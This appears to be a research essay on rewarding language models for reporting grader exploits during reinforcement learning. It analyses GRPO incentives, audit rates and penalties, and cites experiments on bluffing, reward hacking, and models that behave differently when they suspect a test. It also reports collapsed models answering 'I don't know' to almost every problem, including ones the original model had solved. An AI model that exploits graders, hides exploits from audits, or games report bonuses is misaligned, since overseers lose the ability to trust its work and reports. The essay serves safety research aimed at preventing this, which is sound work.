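Rewarding the report separately works only if none of that reward reaches the task part. The appeal essay warns that any that did would teach the model to use exploits that are easy to admit, so that it has something to confess. Suppose a programming error adds the report's bonus of 1 to the reward for the whole attempt, and the developer checks every report. An easily proven exploit, whose report has a 90% chance of being upheld, would earn 1.9 on average. One with a 40% chance would earn 1.4, and honest work could earn at most 1.

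The essay describes this leak as easy to prevent, because the training code can avoid applying the report's reward to the earlier text. It expresses less confidence about the effect of shared weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The same weights produce both the work and the report, so what the model learns from one can change the other.

In the essay's scheme, the model states the probability that the verifier will find the exploit it is confessing to, and it is rewarded for accuracy. A model that becomes good at this has learned which exploits the verifier misses, and it could use that knowledge in its next task.

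A developer can reduce the risk by training only a small added component that produces the probabilities, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They could go further and train a separate copy of the model to write the reports. But Barak and colleagues think using the same weights for the task and the report may be an advantage, because the model can then draw on its internal state during the task, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this improves confessions, so it is unclear how much accuracy a separate reporter would lose.

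## Does reinforcement learning follow these incentives?

Rewards only determine which attempts the training update strengthens, but the inequalities compare average rewards as though the model calculated them and picked the best option. A commenter raised this objection to the proposal that lets a model see its score, writing that reward is only a number the algorithm uses to calculate an update and that a model doesn't naturally prefer the updates that high rewards produce.

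*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with the family of methods that includes GRPO won't come to value reward above everything else. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The writer gwern disagrees, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

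Incentive compatibility doesn't depend on who is right, because we can restate it as a claim about the direction of updates. If true reports earn more on average than exploits, and both occur in the same group of attempts, the update should on average make reports more likely.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested a similar claim about audits. The researchers used the model's state at the start of each run to calculate whether the first updates would strengthen or weaken exploits under a given audit rule. From this, they predicted whether the run would end with almost no exploits or with many. They were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded predictions in advance. The size of the calculated effect was less informative. One rule looked better by this measure than the researchers' main method, but it left exploits in 48% of late attempts, compared with 31% for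 the main method.

An update can only compare attempts that occur. If a model reports a flaw in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no report, and the bonus has no effect on them. When the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, the expected push towards reporting is proportional to

u(1 − u) × (average payoff of a report − average payoff of the alternative)

where u is the chance that the model reports. The push is about 25 times weaker at u = 1% than at u = 50%, and it is zero at u = 0, so no bonus can teach a model that never reports. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work showing that a rare correct action can become rarer when groups don't happen to include it, even while the model's overall success improves.

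The first reports therefore have to come from somewhere else. Gomez's models reported problems without any training once they had a tool for reporting them. Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned their two code models on 1,059 examples, about half of which were buggy programs with an input that exposed the bug.

### An easy claim against one that needs proof

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment is the closest test of whether training follows the bonus inequality. In the code task, half of the Python functions were correct and half had a single change that broke them. Calling a function correct always earned b, here 0.3, even if the model was bluffing about a buggy function. Calling it buggy earned r only if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug.

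The logic puzzles had the same structure. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. The model earned b = 0.6 for claiming without proof that the goal followed. It earned r for claiming that the goal didn't follow only if it listed everything that did, with reasons. In the school mathematics task, "I don't know" was the safe option, while a correct answer earned more and a wrong one brought a penalty. Chow's rule for abstaining describes this situation.

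Let p be the probability that an attempted proof is valid, and suppose a group of n answers about a buggy function contains m bluffs. The group's average reward is [mb + (n − m)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the average payoff of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

- bluff: (n − m)(b − pr)/n
- attempted proof: m(pr − b)/n

The update shifts the model towards proof when pr/b is above 1 and towards bluffing when it is below 1, whatever the mix of answers. In a reporting scheme, b is the reward for silent exploitation, r is the bonus, and p is the chance that somebody checks a true report and upholds it.

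To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning and then varied r/b. They measured honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy, or the equivalent in the other tasks. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. In the table, "practised" means that the model was first trained with rewards only for valid proofs.

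| Condition | p before training | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, practised | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Puzzles with three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, practised | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
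| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed in any condition. The predicted threshold of 1 falls within four of the six complete ranges and above the other two. Most of the limits are based on one or two runs, and the ranges for code are too wide to locate the threshold.

The clearest evidence that p matters comes from the three-level puzzles. With r at 1.39 times b in both cases, none of the three runs that started from the original model survived, while all three that started from the practised model did. The practised model's proofs were valid more often, which raised pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07.

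In the two school mathematics runs at 0.78, the collapse was so severe that the models replied "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

### Practice can rescue honesty

Below the threshold, every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model towards bluffing, so attempted proofs become rarer. But training also improves the proofs, which raises p. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which honesty recovers if pr rises above b while the model still attempts proofs, and otherwise disappears for good.

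They tested this explanation with a *lottery*. In these control runs, an honest answer earned r with probability equal to the starting value of p, whether or not its proof was valid. At the start, the lottery gave the same average reward as the real check, but it didn't reward better proofs. In nine matched pairs of puzzle runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. With the real check, five survived, two ended in between, and two collapsed.

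At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four checked runs on two-level puzzles fell to a low of 6% in one run and 30% to 48% in the other three, but ended between 68% and 85%. The rate of valid proofs rose from 77% to 86% or 87%, which brought pr/b above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 points of a 12-point rise in validity during training to better proofs and 1 point to the model choosing easier puzzles.

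Recovery was possible only close to the threshold. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, and at 0.80 none did. Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast before the three runs on the three-level puzzles at 0.92 finished. They gave each run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none recovered.

For a reporting scheme, these results favour paying for confirmed evidence over paying a fixed share of reports at random. Occasional checks still reward better evidence, because a checked report earns the bonus only if it is valid. But practice can raise p only by helping more true reports pass a check. If the developer checks a quarter of reports, p can't exceed 0.25 however good the reports become. At that rate, raising the pass rate for true reports from 77% to 87% would lower the smallest workable bonus from 5.19 to 4.60.

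A collapsed model may still recognise the truth. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether a puzzle's goal followed. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the models now gave almost the same answer to every puzzle. A model that has stopped reporting broken graders might also still recognise them.

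### Why honesty first falls

Honesty sometimes fell even when pr/b was above 1. When pr/b was 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen code model identified fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

The cause is what the model learns from correct functions. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training rewards it. The update doesn't stay confined to correct functions, however, and makes the model more inclined to answer "correct" in general. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest about buggy functions only when

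pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = g × (W₂c) / (W₁b)

- W₁ measures how undecided the model is about buggy functions. It adds up u(1 − u) over them, where u is now the chance that the model answers "buggy". W₂ is the same sum for correct functions.
- c is the average reward that the model loses by calling a correct function buggy.
- g measures how strongly an update on a correct function changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function.

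In this condition, p gives more weight to the functions on which the model is undecided. At the start, g and W₂/W₁ were close to 1 for both code models. Since c equals b on this task, the right-hand side was about 2, or about 2.1 with the ordinary p. As the model became sure about correct functions, W₂ shrank and κ fell, so the requirement approached pr/b > 1.

On two-level puzzles the dip was much smaller. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. Honesty started rising only at about step 30, although κ had fallen far enough for this between steps 11 and 18. Part of the delay comes from the optimizer averaging each update with earlier ones.

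To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training in one run. The dip disappeared, and the Qwen model identified 92% of buggy functions at step 10, compared with 26% before. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy. A developer who used only tasks with flawed graders to train a model to report them would risk the same result, so the training set also needs tasks with sound graders. Including those tasks could make reports rarer at first, which might lead the developer to abandon a scheme that would have recovered.

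### When a large bonus spreads to sound graders

Training on buggy functions can also affect how the model answers on correct ones. If proof earns a much larger reward than bluffing, the push to answer "buggy" on buggy functions can outweigh what the model learns from correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that, for the two code models, this would happen when the reward for proof was more than about 2.15 to 2.2 times the reward for bluffing.

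They trained each model once below this ceiling and once above it. At a ratio of 2, the share of correct functions that the model called correct went from 80% to 79% over 100 steps for the Qwen model and from 74% to 78% for Phi-3.5-mini. At a ratio of 3, these shares fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps before recovering to 45% and 52%. In the same runs, the share of buggy functions that the models identified rose to 93% and 87% after 100 steps, so a developer who counted only true reports would have thought the larger reward was working better.

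The inequalities for the bonus set no such ceiling when checks never accept a false claim. On two-level puzzles, the measured values put the ceiling near 4, higher than any ratio in the experiment. There, a model earned 1 for correctly proving that a goal followed, which gave it a strong reason to keep giving that answer.

The same formula gives a rough ceiling for reports about graders. Suppose that 30% of graders are flawed, that the model is equally undecided about reporting on flawed and sound ones, and that updates carry over fully between them. Silent exploitation earns 1. The developer checks a quarter of reports, and the checks uphold 90% of true reports and no spurious ones. Reporting of sound graders then starts to spread when

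0.3 × (average payoff of a true report − 1) > 0.7 × (honest score − average payoff of a spurious report)

| Task | Penalty (L) | Smallest bonus | Bonus at which false reports start to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, honest score 0.05 | 0 | 4.44 | 4.96 |
| Hard task, honest score 0.05 | 1 | 4.56 | 7.67 |
| Maze, honest score 0.6 | 0 | 4.44 | 10.67 |

On the hard task, an honest attempt earns so little when the grader is sound that a slightly generous bonus is enough to teach false reporting. A penalty helps even though false reports never pass a check. The calculation also implies that reports at first become rarer with any bonus between the two in each row. These figures depend on assumed values that nobody has measured for graders, and the ceiling on the bonus will move during training as the model becomes more certain.

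### Paying generously and then cutting the reward

Practice raises p and the dip fades, so a model already trained under a high reward should stay honest under a lower one. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with pr/b above 1 and real checks, then lowering the reward once the model's current rate of valid proofs is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower reward.

On two-level puzzles, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then for another 100 at 0.95. The 0.95 was calculated with the original p, but the model's proofs had improved, which made the effective ratio 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest during the second 100 steps and avoided the deep dip seen in models trained at 0.95 from the start.

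The effect was larger on three-level puzzles. After practice that rewarded only valid proofs, three runs at a ratio of 0.92 stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that started at that ratio without this practice fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then ended between 20% and 47%.

The checks in the generous phase mattered too. When Bottman and Oblomkov used the lottery for that phase on two-level puzzles, the rate of valid proofs didn't improve. After the cut, honesty fell to 29%, then recovered to 83%.

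A developer could apply this to reports by checking all of them at first, while the model learns to write good ones. Reducing the check rate later is riskier than reducing the bonus by a few per cent, because it can make p several times smaller, and the bonus would have to rise to match.

### How this differs from reporting a broken grader

The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code condition had only one run. Larger models may explore more or transfer less of what they learn between kinds of tasks, and either would change the dip and the ceiling.

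The flaws were also in the programs the model examined, while the grader worked as Bottman and Oblomkov intended. The model had to give a verdict on every program, so it never had to notice a problem that nobody had asked about. A model with a broken grader is usually working on some other task and has to realize that a strange test result comes from a fault in the test. Bluffing also took no skill in the experiment, because a bluff was one word, while an exploit may take many steps to discover.

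Bottman and Oblomkov checked every certificate with a program that never accepted a false one. A reporting scheme would check only some reports, and would accept some false reports and reject some true ones. It might also penalise rejected reports, whereas only the school mathematics task penalised wrong answers. The results therefore support the direction of the bonus inequality, but they don't test a low check rate or an unreliable judge.

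### Why a heavy fine can lose its weight

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov omitted this step from all their runs. In the earlier examples, this division made the size of a rare bonus or penalty irrelevant.

Suppose n − 1 attempts in a group earn the same reward and a penalty lowers the last attempt's reward by L. The group's average falls by L/n, so the penalised attempt lies L(n − 1)/n below it. The standard deviation is L√(n − 1)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

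−√(n − 1)

The penalty cancels out, so the advantage in a group of eight is −2.65 whether L is 1 or 1,000. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* proves that advantages have a limit of this kind, however extreme the reward. It defines the standard deviation differently, so its limit for eight attempts is −2.47.

The next table shows how this affects a developer who checks less often and raises the penalty to compensate. It assumes that one attempt in eight is a spurious report. A check always rejects that report, and without a check it earns the same reward as the other seven attempts.

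| Share of reports checked | Penalty (L) | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| 20% | 5 | −0.88 | −0.53 |
| 10% | 10 | −0.88 | −0.26 |
| 2% | 50 | −0.88 | −0.05 |

The division makes the average deterrent shrink in proportion to the check rate, when it would otherwise stay the same, so Becker's argument for rare checks and heavy fines no longer holds.

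*Audit Where Hacks Pay* found this in training. It audited 28% of passing answers on an arithmetic task and lowered the reward for a caught exploit to −5.94 to make up for the exploits it didn't audit. Exploits fell to 0.82% of attempts without the division but stayed at 19.06% with it. Each figure comes from a single run. With the division, when one exploit was caught in a group of four exploits and four honest failures, it received an advantage of −2.42, and the three uncaught exploits received +0.59 each.

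On a programming task that kept the division, the researchers audited 10% of passing answers and lowered the reward for a caught exploit to −11.5. Exploits fell to about 2% of attempts by step 20 but rose to 10% by step 40. When the researchers continued the run, exploits reached 45% within ten steps.

The division can also change which option training favours when neither receives a penalty, because it gives more weight to how often an option wins than to how much it wins. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that in their two-level puzzles, where 77% of proofs were valid, the division would lower the threshold from pr/b = 1 to about 0.77. They didn't test this.

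One remedy is to scale the penalty after the division. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested a design in which the training code calculates a group's advantages with and without the audit, then multiplies the difference by a factor that makes up for the groups it didn't audit. In one run on the programming task with 10% audits, this reduced exploits to 0.82% of attempts. But the large corrections also add noise. On the arithmetic task, at a higher audit rate, models trained this way scored 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower on test problems than models trained with the researchers' preferred method.

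The preferred method uses smaller penalties and audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. This order is used because an uncaught exploit gets the largest advantage when few other attempts pass. In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 if the exploit is the only pass and 0.97 if eight attempts pass. On the programming task, auditing a third of passes in this order reduced exploits to near zero in all three runs, while auditing groups in random order left them in 36% to 52% of late attempts. For a reporting scheme, this suggests using silent audits first on tasks where only one or two attempts passed.

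Neither version of GRPO can discourage something that every attempt in a group does. If all eight attempts use the same exploit and an audit catches one, the update makes that attempt's text less likely and the text of the other seven more likely. The advantages add up to zero, so the update does not make the shared exploit more or less likely overall. Training can shift the model away from the exploit only if the group also contains an honest attempt or a report.

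### Does it help to tell the model about the bonus?

Under the proposal that lets a model see its score first, the model would be told that good reports earn more reward than exploits. If the model acts on this, it could make its first reports, which the bonus could then reinforce.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that beliefs about a grader can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

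The models came from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

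Training on exploits strengthened this sensitivity. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 33 percentage points on average. For a version that other researchers had trained to exploit graders, the shift was 86 points. The models for which a reporting scheme is most needed may therefore also respond most to an announced bonus.

These results qualify the claim that a model in training responds only to rewards it has already received. A late version of o3 might respond to an announced penalty before incurring one. If so, announcing rare but heavy penalties could deter it more than the training updates those penalties produce. This is a conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues didn't test penalties or reports. They also don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to achieve something else, and their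 results don't settle the dispute over Turner's essay.

A notice in the prompt may work less well than beliefs instilled by fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. A model told about a bonus for reporting flaws could report them because it thought somebody was testing its honesty. A developer could check this by training some models with the notice and others without it, under the same payments.

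Announcing a bonus doesn't replace awarding it. If a model is told that valid reports earn 5 but they actually earn less than exploits, the updates will weaken reporting whenever reports and exploits occur together. If the announcement does work, it could make reporting depend on the model's belief that a grader rewards it. Højmark and colleagues warn that models which follow the grader may behave unpredictably when no grader is present. After training, a developer would need to test whether the model still reports flaws when the prompt doesn't mention a bonus and when the model has reason to think nobody is scoring it.
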